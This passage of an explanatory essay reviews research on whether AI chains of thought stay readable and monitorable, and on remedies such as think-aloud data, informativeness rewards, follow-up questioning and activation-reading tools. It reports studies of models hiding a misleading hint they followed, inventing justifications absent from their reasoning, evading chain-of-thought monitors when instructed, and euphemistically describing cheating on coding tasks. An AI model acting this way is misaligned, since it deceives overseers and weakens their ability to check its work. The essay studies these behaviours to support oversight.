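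The experiment used two chat models with about 3 billion parameters. When the reference answers were mathematical proofs, the chains of thought almost disappeared. Llama's average chain shrank from 474 tokens to 9, about 5 of which were formatting. The models predicted the proofs about as well as models that had imitated the proofs without a chain.

On competition problems with short answers, the chains of thought shrank at first and then recovered. Llama's average went from 327 tokens to 299 by the end of training, and Qwen's grew from 222 to 381. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the untrained models gave reference answers a higher probability after shorter chains, which would explain the early drop. They can't fully explain why the chains recovered only when the reference answers were short. One possibility they suggest is that a model can reason silently while writing a long proof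 but has to do its reasoning before stating a short answer.

The models kept writing reasoning chains when the target was a bare answer, but stopped when it was a long text. This is the opposite of what we would expect if terse answers simply taught models to write terse chains. Whether the models keep a chain seems to depend on whether it makes the answer easier to predict. If so, this kind of training would probably remove the chain before "Take paracetamol instead" when the model could already predict that reply from the question, but keep the chain before the result of a hard calculation. Penalizing short chains kept them long but made the models' predictions worse.

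### Can a model keep two styles apart?

Several developers sell models that either reason first or answer at once, depending on a label in the prompt. These models learn both styles with the same weights. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one on 80,000 mathematics examples. A little under half of these were direct solutions from the NuminaMath collection.

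With reasoning switched on, this model averaged 4,539 tokens on a set of MATH problems. A model trained only on examples with reasoning averaged 4,341 and was almost equally accurate. Training on more than 30,000 shorter solutions had therefore not shortened the model's chain of thought.

Habits from the reasoning did spread to the replies. With reasoning switched off, the mixed model's replies averaged 2,971 tokens, compared with 430 for a model trained only on direct solutions. They were full of words such as "wait" and "hmm", which are typical of a chain of thought. Wang and colleagues reduced this leakage by teaching the model to reason first and introducing the direct solutions later, but they couldn't eliminate it.

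The labels probably made it easier for the model to keep the styles apart, and ordinary conversational data has no such labels. But a reasoning model always writes its reply after its chain of thought, and that position could work as a label too. If so, training on replies that follow a full chain of thought should be safer than training on replies alone.

When reasoning is switched off, an overseer can read only the model's reply, and training on examples without reasoning shortens that reply. In *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples with written reasoning, then tested it with reasoning switched off. It solved 77% of a set of AIME problems within 16 attempts and averaged 7,961 tokens per response. When they added examples without reasoning to the training, the average fell to 1,642 tokens and the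 share of problems solved fell to 43%. Accuracy dropped noticeably even when such examples made up only 1% of the mixture.

On AIME, the model trained only on reasoning examples wrote replies more than twice as long as the original model's with reasoning switched off. Wu and colleagues describe this model as reasoning implicitly, but much of its reasoning had probably just moved into the reply. An overseer could still read it there, until training on the direct examples removed it.

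Reasoning models that have finished training also show that a full chain can come before a very short reply. *Lie to Me* found that models acknowledge hints far more often in their chains than in their answers. Its companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compares the chain and the answer case by case. It covers 10,506 responses in which 12 open models followed a misleading hint, and searches both texts for words connected with the hint.

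| Where the words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Chain only | 55.4% |
| Chain and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Chains were not reliably shorter when the answer left out the hint. The median chain had 4,276 tokens when only the chain mentioned the hint and 4,832 when the answer mentioned it too, but Young found no consistent difference within models. In one case, Step-3.5-Flash's chain reached the right answer to an anatomy question about the airways, identified the conflict with the supplied answer key, and then followed the key, and the whole reply was the letter "C".

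One-letter answers to multiple-choice questions account for most of the omissions in the models that omitted the most, and an answer that short can't mention anything else. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much a conversational reply would leave out. But the one-letter answers are useful evidence on whether terseness spreads to the reasoning, because they are about as terse as a reply can be and the chains of thought before them were thousands of tokens long.

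The share of chain-only cases ranged from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash. Young suggests that rewarding only correct answers doesn't push models to make their chains and replies agree, but the study didn't compare training methods. It also can't show whether the chains would have been even fuller if the same models had learned to give longer replies.

In some cases the reply gave reasoning that was not in the chain of thought, which is worse than leaving reasoning out. In one example, DeepSeek-R1's chain gave medical reasons for one option, but the model then followed a hint and chose another, a false statement about diabetes and urinary catheters. Its reply explained the false statement with a mechanism involving diluted urine that the chain never mentioned. An overseer who saw only the reply would have found a complete, readable argument and had no reason to suspect a missing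 step.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) adds that models have little control over the form of their chains of thought, even when a user tells them how to write. A model is therefore less likely to deliberately carry a style over from its replies, but training can change its chain of thought without deliberate control. OpenAI has since reported evidence that its Astra-class models could evade its chain-of-thought monitors when instructed to, so this limitation may be weakening.

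## Can imitating people make reasoning easier to read?

A chain of thought is readable because language models learn to write by predicting text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer doesn't directly reward a model for keeping its reasoning in clear English, or in any one language. On this view, imitating people helps overseers follow a model's reasoning, contrary to the worry about terse answers, and developers should probably train models to do more of it.

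### DeepSeek's two models

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran something close to a test of this. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two reasoning models built on the same base model. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of reasoning. It rewarded the model only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

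The second model, R1, began by imitating a few thousand readable chains. According to the supplement to the DeepSeek-R1 paper, the developers had R1-Zero write several chains for each problem and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format, using rules to reject repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the chains in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of them in the same way, and people checked the results. The wording of these examples was therefore partly human, but the reasoning came from R1-Zero, which had learned to reason by trial and error.

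The developers' verdict on R1-Zero's readability seems to rest on their own reading of its chains, not on a test with other readers. They did measure one part of readability. While R1 was learning by reinforcement, it got an extra reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain

If a 200-word chain for an English question contains 20 Chinese words, the reward is 0.9. A string of random English words would get 1, and so would a single English sentence that left out all the working. The reward can therefore prevent one kind of illegibility, the mixing of languages, but it doesn't encourage the model to include more of its working.

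The team tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had imitated the same readable examples. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as reinforcement learning went on. Adding the reward kept the language consistent, with little change in mathematics scores and a slight drop in coding scores. Imitation had given the model a readable style, but the model drifted away from that style when later training did not reward it.

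It is harder to work out how much performance the full-sized model loses when its reasoning is made more readable. The table gives scores in percent at different stages of R1's training.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after imitation only | R1 after its first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese school olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
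| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The large drop after imitation was measured before R1 had any reinforcement learning of its own. Guo and colleagues attribute it to the small number of examples. The next column is a fairer comparison. In it, R1 was 4 points behind R1-Zero on AIME and 14 behind on the olympiad, but 13.5 ahead on programming. The final model still trailed R1-Zero on the olympiad and the science questions. The two models' training differed in several other ways, so we can't attribute these gaps to readability alone.

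Imitation also made R1's replies fuller than R1-Zero's. R1-Zero wrote long chains of reasoning but replied with only the final answer, although nobody had fine-tuned it on terse human answers. Its prompt asked for the answer in the reply, and the reward checked only whether that answer was right. For R1's training examples, the developers had a language model turn each chain into a short solution with the key steps. Imitation therefore restored some of the steps missing from the terse replies that reinforcement learning had produced, which is the opposite of the worry that imitation makes reasoning harder to follow.

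### How bad does the reasoning get?

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, compared 14 models and seemed to find a much bigger problem. The open models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters in their chains, then replied in coherent language. Claude models' chains were more legible. Chains were less legible on harder questions and, among models trained in the same way, in larger models.

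Another language model, GPT-4o, scored legibility, giving higher scores to less legible text. For R1, it rated three chains for each of 100 difficult science questions. Jose also tested whether the illegible passages helped, by cutting chains off at a legibility threshold and making the models answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%. Cutting the same amount from a legible chain might also have lowered accuracy, so this figure doesn't show how much the illegible text itself contributed.

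Much of R1's illegibility probably came from a faulty copy of the model. Jose had used R1 through Targon, a company that hosts open models. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist ran the same code with a different provider, Novita.

| R1's results | Targon (original) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
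| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partially correct. Targon's copy was wrong on 78% of the questions whose original chains were least legible, and Novita's on 48%. If the gibberish were an efficient private code, we would expect the copy that wrote it to do better.

Jose found the rerun convincing and conceded that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. The grader had also given some bad scores to reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. Jose still thinks text people can't read may help a model somewhat, even if readable reasoning would help it more. In a larger sample of 100 chains for each of 100 questions, legibility and correctness had very little overall correlation.

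The correction makes it harder to judge how much R1's readable examples helped. In the original data, R1-Zero's average illegibility score was 4.59, only slightly worse than R1's 4.30, which suggested that the examples made almost no difference. If R1's true score is nearer 2.3, they may have helped a good deal. But the rerun covered only R1, and R1-Zero's score might also have fallen with a better provider. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models, and the limitations of using a language model as the judge.

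### Where does clipped reasoning come from?

A milder change is that a model's reasoning starts to read like hurried notes. OpenAI gives examples from two models answering the same physics question. Some particles reach a detector a third of the time, and the model has to say how much faster they must travel for two-thirds to reach it. GPT-5.5 wrote "Particles decay exponentially in lab", followed by a formula for the share that survives and the result. GPT-5.6 Sol went straight to this calculation:

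20 × ln(3) ÷ ln(3 ÷ 2) ≈ 54.2

The missing "the" in GPT-5.5's sentence costs the reader nothing. Sol's line is just as easy to read, but a reader who doesn't know the decay law can't tell where it came from. Leaving out words and leaving out steps are different things, although both make a chain shorter. (The prompt had told the models to alternate capital and small letters, and Sol apparently switched to symbols to get round this, so the example doesn't show how it normally reasons.)

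Researchers disagree about where the clipped style comes from. In the open model DeepSeek V3.2, it can develop within a single chain of thought. On puzzles about the order of events, the model begins with nearly complete sentences, then drops verbs and spaces and shortens the names in the puzzle. DeepSeek trained this model with a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. Some people see the shorthand as the start of the model's own compressed language, which could become harder to read with more training.

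The details of the shorthand don't fit that theory very well. "Dog" is one token for the model, but its abbreviation "Dg" is two. One passage full of such abbreviations took 92 tokens and would have taken only 89 with the names written out. Abbreviating this way saves a person keystrokes but doesn't save the model any tokens. Models' English reasoning also sometimes includes Chinese phrases, and a few of these contain a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a mistake people make when they type Chinese phonetically. So the model is probably imitating people's hurried notes, which it saw long before it learned to reason at length.

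OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, is harder to explain this way. It wrote phrases like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which don't resemble anyone's notes. One explanation is that o3 had already begun to use ordinary words in new senses, and later safety training caused most of the repetition. Sceptics reply that other developers' models don't seem to write anything quite as strange, so o3's language may come from one unusual training process.

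An overseer may not be able to read shorthand even if it is entirely human. People who write notes to themselves already know the context, so they can leave out far more than a pharmacist can when talking to a customer. A stranger would therefore find the notes harder to follow than an overheard conversation. A model might learn this terseness from people without imitating their answers, if a length penalty makes it draw more on the private notes in its earlier training text.

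More recently, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, read GPT-6 Astra's raw chains of thought for OpenAI's system card. It found that Astra reasons in a compressed style, more so than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The testers could generally understand the reasoning but found more unclear phrases, some of which they expected to make sense to a reader with the right context. Their tests used single questions, but they have preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning may become less legible later in long tasks.

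Readable wording can also mislead an overseer. When the models cheated on OpenAI's impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while Sol was more explicit about getting around the rules. OpenAI calls Astra's wording mildly euphemistic and doesn't take it as proof of deliberate concealment.

Astra may also write less because it has less need to. On a measure like Greenblatt's, the institute found that Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes without writing anything down, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. But OpenAI also suggests that Astra has less need, as well as less tendency, to put its reasoning into words.

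R1-Zero's training shows that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically make reasoning terse. R1-Zero had no example chains to imitate and no reward for brevity, and its chains grew steadily longer. Words such as "wait", "check" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Reinforcement learning seems to shorten chains when it rewards brevity or when the model can get the answer without writing much. Neither requires terse human answers, so an overseer who notices a new model's reasoning getting shorter can't assume that it learned this from people's replies. Even R1-Zero doesn't completely rule out human influence, though, because its base model was trained on web pages and books.

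### What readers find easy to follow

The reasoning chains most useful for training a model may be the ones people least like to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared four kinds of reasoning about questions such as which of several facts were true at the same time: R1's own chains, summaries of those chains in under 100 words, explanations written afterwards, and short correct derivations produced by an algorithm. They fine-tuned four small models on each kind. R1's chains gave the best accuracy in three of the four models, and the algorithm's derivations did worse than the summaries or explanations.

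They also showed the reasoning to 100 people, 25 for each kind. Each person read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5.

| What people rated | R1's chains | Summaries | Explanations | Algorithm's derivations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could follow each step" | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| How mentally demanding it was | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

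The second row is the most interesting for an overseer. People reported fewer gaps in the summaries than in the chains, even though a summary of fewer than 100 words should contain no more of the reasoning than the full chain. They may have been right in a sense, because each question depended on only one or two facts, so a short summary could include every step that mattered. But readers may also notice gaps mainly when they get lost, which rarely happens with a short, fluent text. Mittal and Arike suspected that model judges make a similar mistake.

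These ratings are impressions, and the raters didn't have to find mistakes in the reasoning. No study seems to vary the length of a chain and count how many errors human checkers catch. The result could go either way, because long chains tire people out, as the ratings for mental effort suggest, but short ones give them less to check. Roytburg and colleagues instead judge a chain partly by how it affects weaker models that use it, although a weak model may not have trouble with the same gaps as a person.

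The algorithm's derivations got the best ratings for clarity, so imitating people isn't the only way to make reasoning readable. A simple template works well when every question has the same form. Writing one for an open-ended task, such as planning a patient's treatment, would be much harder.

### Borrowing the wording without the omissions

DeepSeek's developers used human examples for style but didn't trust them for content. They trained R1-Zero without imitation, partly because people's answers often omit important parts of the reasoning, such as reflecting on a method and verifying the result. Omitting these steps makes a solution easier to read, but an overseer can't tell whether anybody checked it.

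R1's training shows that a developer can make reasoning easier to read without making it terse. In the later and larger set of examples used to fine-tune R1, the mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens. The developers had removed chains with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code because they were hard to read. For some of the other examples, they asked for short paragraphs and a conversational tone. None of this requires removing steps. By contrast, when Simonds and Lau trained a model on official competition solutions, it copied both the polished style and the brevity of those solutions.

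Human examples can therefore make reasoning easier to read but less complete, depending on whether people supply only the wording or also decide what to leave out. The DeepSeek comparison is fairly good evidence that they can make reasoning easier to read. The evidence that they can make it less complete comes from different experiments, none of which measured both readability and completeness in the same model before and after imitation.

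A developer who checks only whether reasoning is easy to read could think it has improved when it actually leaves more out. The risk is greater if a human style also makes readers less critical. DeepSeek's developers chose a first-person style for R1 because users find it more intuitive and engaging, but they warn that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

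## How can a model give short replies and still show its steps?

A short reply does little to hinder oversight if the overseer can find the missing steps elsewhere. Some reasoning models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before a one-letter answer. Developers can protect that reasoning by filling the gaps in the solutions they train on, or by having separate models write the reasoning and the reply. They can also train on recordings of people thinking, reward chains of thought for being informative, question a model after it has replied, or try to read its internal activity. These remedies solve different problems. A model trained to write a fuller chain of thought still hides any steps it does silently. Tools for reading internal activity are aimed at those hidden steps, but they don't make the model write more.

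### Recording people as they think

A pharmacist thinking aloud has no reason to skip steps for a listener, and might mutter "lisinopril, that's an ACE inhibitor, so not ibuprofen". That would be a much better example of reasoning than "Take paracetamol instead."

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust what people say about their own thinking. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon described when to trust it. They argued that people can report what they are attending to at the moment. Saying a thought aloud shouldn't change the thinking if the thought is already in words, and describing a mental image should only slow it down. Explaining a thought is riskier, because the speaker may have to think of reasons they wouldn't otherwise have considered.

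In a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on people's accuracy (a correlation of −0.03), although they tended to take longer. Asking people to explain themselves did change their performance, usually for the better. A developer who wants to record ordinary reasoning should therefore ask people to think aloud rather than justify each step.

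The meta-analysis shows that thinking aloud rarely disturbs the task, but it doesn't show that people say everything they think. Ericsson and Simon themselves expected people to report few thoughts when using well-practised skills. An experienced pharmacist may see the two drugs together and know the answer without any intermediate thought to report.

People can also be unaware of what influenced them. In one study in Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% chose the pair on the far left, but no shopper mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

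They also described a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier that closely resembles a hint test. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third acknowledged the hint. One participant, a psychology professor, said the idea had come from imagining monkeys swinging through trees.

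Ericsson and Simon replied that many of these people had to explain, after the event, causes they had never attended to. If they are right, recordings of people thinking aloud could supply many of the steps that terse answers omit, but would rarely mention influences the speakers hadn't noticed. A model that imitated the recordings perfectly might write out a long calculation and still not mention that a professor's hint influenced its answer.

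The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, wanted to test whether training a language model to produce written thoughts would make the model easier to understand. For its Visible Thoughts Project, MIRI (2021) tried to buy a large collection of text adventures, in which a player types actions and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. Writers would add the thoughts behind the dungeon master's text. MIRI offered $200,000 in prizes for the first parts of the collection and another $1 million for anyone who could produce it on a large scale.

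The thoughts would have been expensive. MIRI was willing to pay $20 for each step of a partly finished adventure, so one early submission of 266 steps would have earned $5,320. Writers also composed the thoughts for a story rather than recording them while solving a problem, which is closer to explaining than to thinking aloud.

Critics at the time raised the more basic problem that a model could learn to predict the thoughts by one internal route and the story by another. Its written thoughts would then look sensible but have no effect on what it wrote next, much like Claude's account of carrying the 1. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the thoughts and see whether the story changed too.

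MIRI shut the project down in May 2024. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that it had hoped the bounty would attract someone who could build an organisation to produce the data, but that didn't happen. Four months later, OpenAI released o1, a model that had learned to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, so developers could get visible reasoning without paying people to write out thoughts.

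Simonds and Lau's experiment with spoken competition solutions is still the closest thing to a test of think-aloud training, but nobody measured whether an overseer could detect more in the trained model's reasoning.

### Rewarding a chain for what it reveals

Another option is to reward the model directly for writing a more informative chain of thought. Developers have been wary of this because a model can learn to write whatever earns the reward without changing how it behaves. The Frontier Model Forum says process supervision, which can involve training the chain itself, may prove worth using even if it makes monitoring harder.

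Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, avoid using a monitor's verdict as the reward. They reward a chain if reading it makes the model's output easier to predict than it would be from the question alone. The technical name for this quantity is conditional mutual information. To estimate it, they have the model answer the same question several times, then check how well each output fits its own chain compared with all the chains in the group. With q for the question, z for the chain and y for the output, the reward is:

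reward = [ln p(y | q, z) − ln(average of p(y | q, z′) over every chain z′ in the group)] / number of tokens in y

Suppose a model writes four chains about the customer who takes lisinopril. After one of them, it replies "Take paracetamol instead." The model gives that reply a probability of 0.8 after that chain, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the top line of the formula is ln 0.8 − ln 0.3, or about 0.98. If all four chains had made the reply equally likely, the reward would have been zero.

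The training caps the reward for chains that are already informative, so that it mainly acts on the least informative ones. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain, which discourages it from inventing a private code. The reward for being informative directly adjusts only the words in the chain, so it doesn't directly encourage longer replies.

The formula has an important weakness with terse replies. A chain can't reveal more about a reply than there is to predict. If the model recommends paracetamol in nearly every attempt, its chains score almost nothing, whether or not they mention kidneys. If the reply does vary, a chain that only names the drug may predict it as well as one that gives the reasons. Anwar and colleagues checked for this kind of copying by deleting answers that appeared in the chains, and the chains' ratings hardly changed. So the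 training didn't just teach the model to state its answer early, though the risk may be greater with conversational replies of three or four words.

They tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B after shortening its reasoning with a length penalty. A second model rated the legibility and coverage of each chain on the scales that Emmons and colleagues devised. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two:

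score = √(legibility × coverage)

A perfectly readable chain with a coverage of 3 therefore scores √12, or about 3.46. The table shows the average score before and after the length penalty, then how much of the loss the new training recovered and how much of the shortening it kept.

| Questions | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
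| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56% | 80% |
| Mixed exam subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42% | 82% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 24% | 73% |

On GPQA, the repair restored more than half of the lost score and undid a fifth of the reduction in length. The recovery was slightly larger, at 61%, when counting only the worst of four chains for each question. Both the shortening and the repair used GPQA questions, so the weaker result on AIME suggests that the improvement carries over only partly to other subjects.

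The same training may also have made the written reasoning matter more to the answer. Anwar and colleagues looked for passages in the GPQA chains that noticeably changed the probability of the model's final answer. About 42% of chains contained such a passage before the shortening, 37% after it, and 42% again after the repair. These differences could be due to chance. More strikingly, most chains had no such passage at any stage.

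The experiment is better evidence that developers can restore lost steps than that they need this formula. For comparison, Anwar and colleagues rewarded the model just for writing longer chains, and this was competitive with their method in the compression experiment. The score also doesn't directly measure monitorability as defined for hint tests, because no monitor had to detect anything. It depends on a model's judgement of coverage, and Mittal and Arike found that such judges can overlook large gaps.

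### Choosing what to train on

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers and the right format sometimes makes a model easier to monitor, without rewarding its chain of thought at all. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that this effect depends heavily on the training data.

They trained two small reasoning models on mathematics, code, science and instruction-following tasks, separately and in combination. They then measured monitorability, mostly with hint tests scored by g-mean². The table shows each model's highest average score.

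| Training data | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following only | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Mathematics, code and science | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| All four together | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics, code and science, then instruction following | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Both models did best when the training was varied and included instruction following. Across the two models, training on science alone raised the score by 0.06 in the first 300 updates, compared with 0.15 for the full mixture. Training on mathematics alone raised it by 0.11, but 0.04 of that was lost by the end. The order of training may matter less than it appears to in the table, because the models in the last row had 1,200 updates and the others had 800.

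Instruction-following tasks set requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. Training on them should therefore be compatible with short replies, though Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether the models could combine a short reply with a full chain of thought. Training only on these tasks also made the smaller model considerably worse at other tasks.

Allowing more room for reasoning during training didn't help. When the smaller model trained on mathematics, its average score was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response and 0.29 with a limit of 8,192. Xiong and colleagues think the extra room encouraged redundant reasoning. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that raising a finished model's effort makes it easier to monitor, because a limit during training affects which habits the model learns.

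The better scores may not reflect more faithful reasoning. Models with higher scores tended to attend more to the prompt when writing both the chain and the answer, and less to the chain when writing the answer. Because the planted cue is in the prompt, a model that refers to the prompt more often could score well even if its chain had little to do with its answer. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability".

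The researchers checked this by changing the conclusion at the end of a chain of reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed too. For Qwen3-4B, the results mostly agreed with the hint tests. For the smaller model, they agreed on mathematics but much less consistently on general questions. Varied training data is a remedy that takes little extra work for developers who already plan to use reinforcement learning, but two models with at most 4 billion parameters are limited evidence for recommending it.

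### Questioning the model after it replies

An overseer can ask a language model about a short reply without making the user read a longer one. Suppose a customer asks a model which painkiller to take and gets a three-word reply. Unlike someone who overhears a pharmacist and can't interrupt to ask about the customer's kidneys, the overseer can save the conversation, add "Why not ibuprofen?" to a copy, and read what the model writes next.

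Guan and colleagues found that asking a model follow-up questions makes it easier to monitor when the monitor can also read the chain of thought the model writes in response. The method needs no further training, and an overseer can save money by using it only on replies that look suspicious or concern something important.

The new chain may recover steps that the model didn't write down the first time, but it may also contain steps that the model has only just worked out. A model that used a shortcut to answer a question about ibuprofen could later give a correct explanation involving the kidneys. That explanation would help an overseer check the advice but would misrepresent how the model reached it. People in Maier's experiment had the same trouble explaining themselves afterwards, even though they weren't trying to conceal anything. A model that concealed its use of a hint in the first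 chain could do so again in the second.

A more demanding test is to have the model predict its own answer in a different case. The overseer can ask whether it would still recommend paracetamol if the customer took amoxicillin instead of lisinopril, then give that case to a fresh copy of the model and compare its answer with the prediction. A wrong prediction would be a good reason to distrust the explanation, although a right one wouldn't prove that the explanation was complete.

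Developers can also get more written reasoning before the reply by paying the "monitorability tax", which means running a smaller model at higher effort in place of a larger one at low effort. The extra cost comes from the number of tokens. A standard transformer does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

In an invented example, a model with 100 billion parameters writes 500 tokens to reach an answer, which takes about 100 trillion operations. A model with 25 billion parameters that needs 4,000 tokens to reach the same answer uses 200 trillion. The developer pays for twice as much computing, and the user may wait longer for a reply of the same length.

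This exchange works only when the larger model would otherwise run below full effort. On the hardest tasks, developers need the largest model at its highest setting, and no smaller model can match it. Those may also be the tasks where oversight matters most. Guan and colleagues found that developers can use the extra computing on the monitor instead. Letting a weak monitor reason for longer made it better at checking a stronger model, and the improvement was steeper when the monitor could read the stronger model's chain of thought.

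### Reading steps that the model never wrote

If a model doesn't write out a step it takes, the most direct remedy is to look for that step in the model's internal activity. This is becoming more urgent. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He and his colleagues worry that overseers who read only text will catch fewer problems as models write out less of their thinking.

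A model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of models to turn these numbers into readable text. Both begin as copies of the model under study. The first receives a set of activations and writes a description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for a close match, which tends to favor descriptions that preserve more of the information in the activations.

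In the pharmacist's case, an overseer could get a description of the model's activations from just before it writes "Take". A useful description might mention a harmful drug combination and a risk to the kidneys. If it mentioned only that questions about ibuprofen often end in paracetamol, the overseer would have some reason to suspect a shortcut. The overseer couldn't easily tell these cases apart from written reasoning, because a model can write about the risk to the kidneys without having used it to choose its answer.

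When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method helped reveal cases in which Claude apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model trained to misbehave, and these agents did better than agents with the comparison tools.

The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. They did become more informative as training went on, but the training doesn't penalize a false detail if the second model ignores it. The first model also began as a copy of a language model, so it can draw on some pharmacology that the copy retained. It might detect signs of ibuprofen and lisinopril in the activations and use that pharmacology to add a mention of the kidneys.

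A simpler kind of tool, called a lens, picks out individual concepts from a model's intermediate layers without composing sentences about them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, though they ask readers to treat this result as preliminary. A lens leaves less room for invented explanations, but an overseer who saw only the word "kidney" couldn't tell whether the model had judged the risk to be serious or dismissed it.

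Anthropic already uses some monitors built on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey considers these tools too unreliable to be a primary line of defence. They also require access to the model's internal activity, which outside overseers of commercial models rarely have. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that researchers still poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work and where they fail.

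For now, a description of internal activity is more useful for raising suspicion than for removing it. If it includes a hint that the chain of thought left out, an overseer knows what to test. But a description with nothing unusual in it doesn't show that the model did nothing unusual, because the tool may have missed something.
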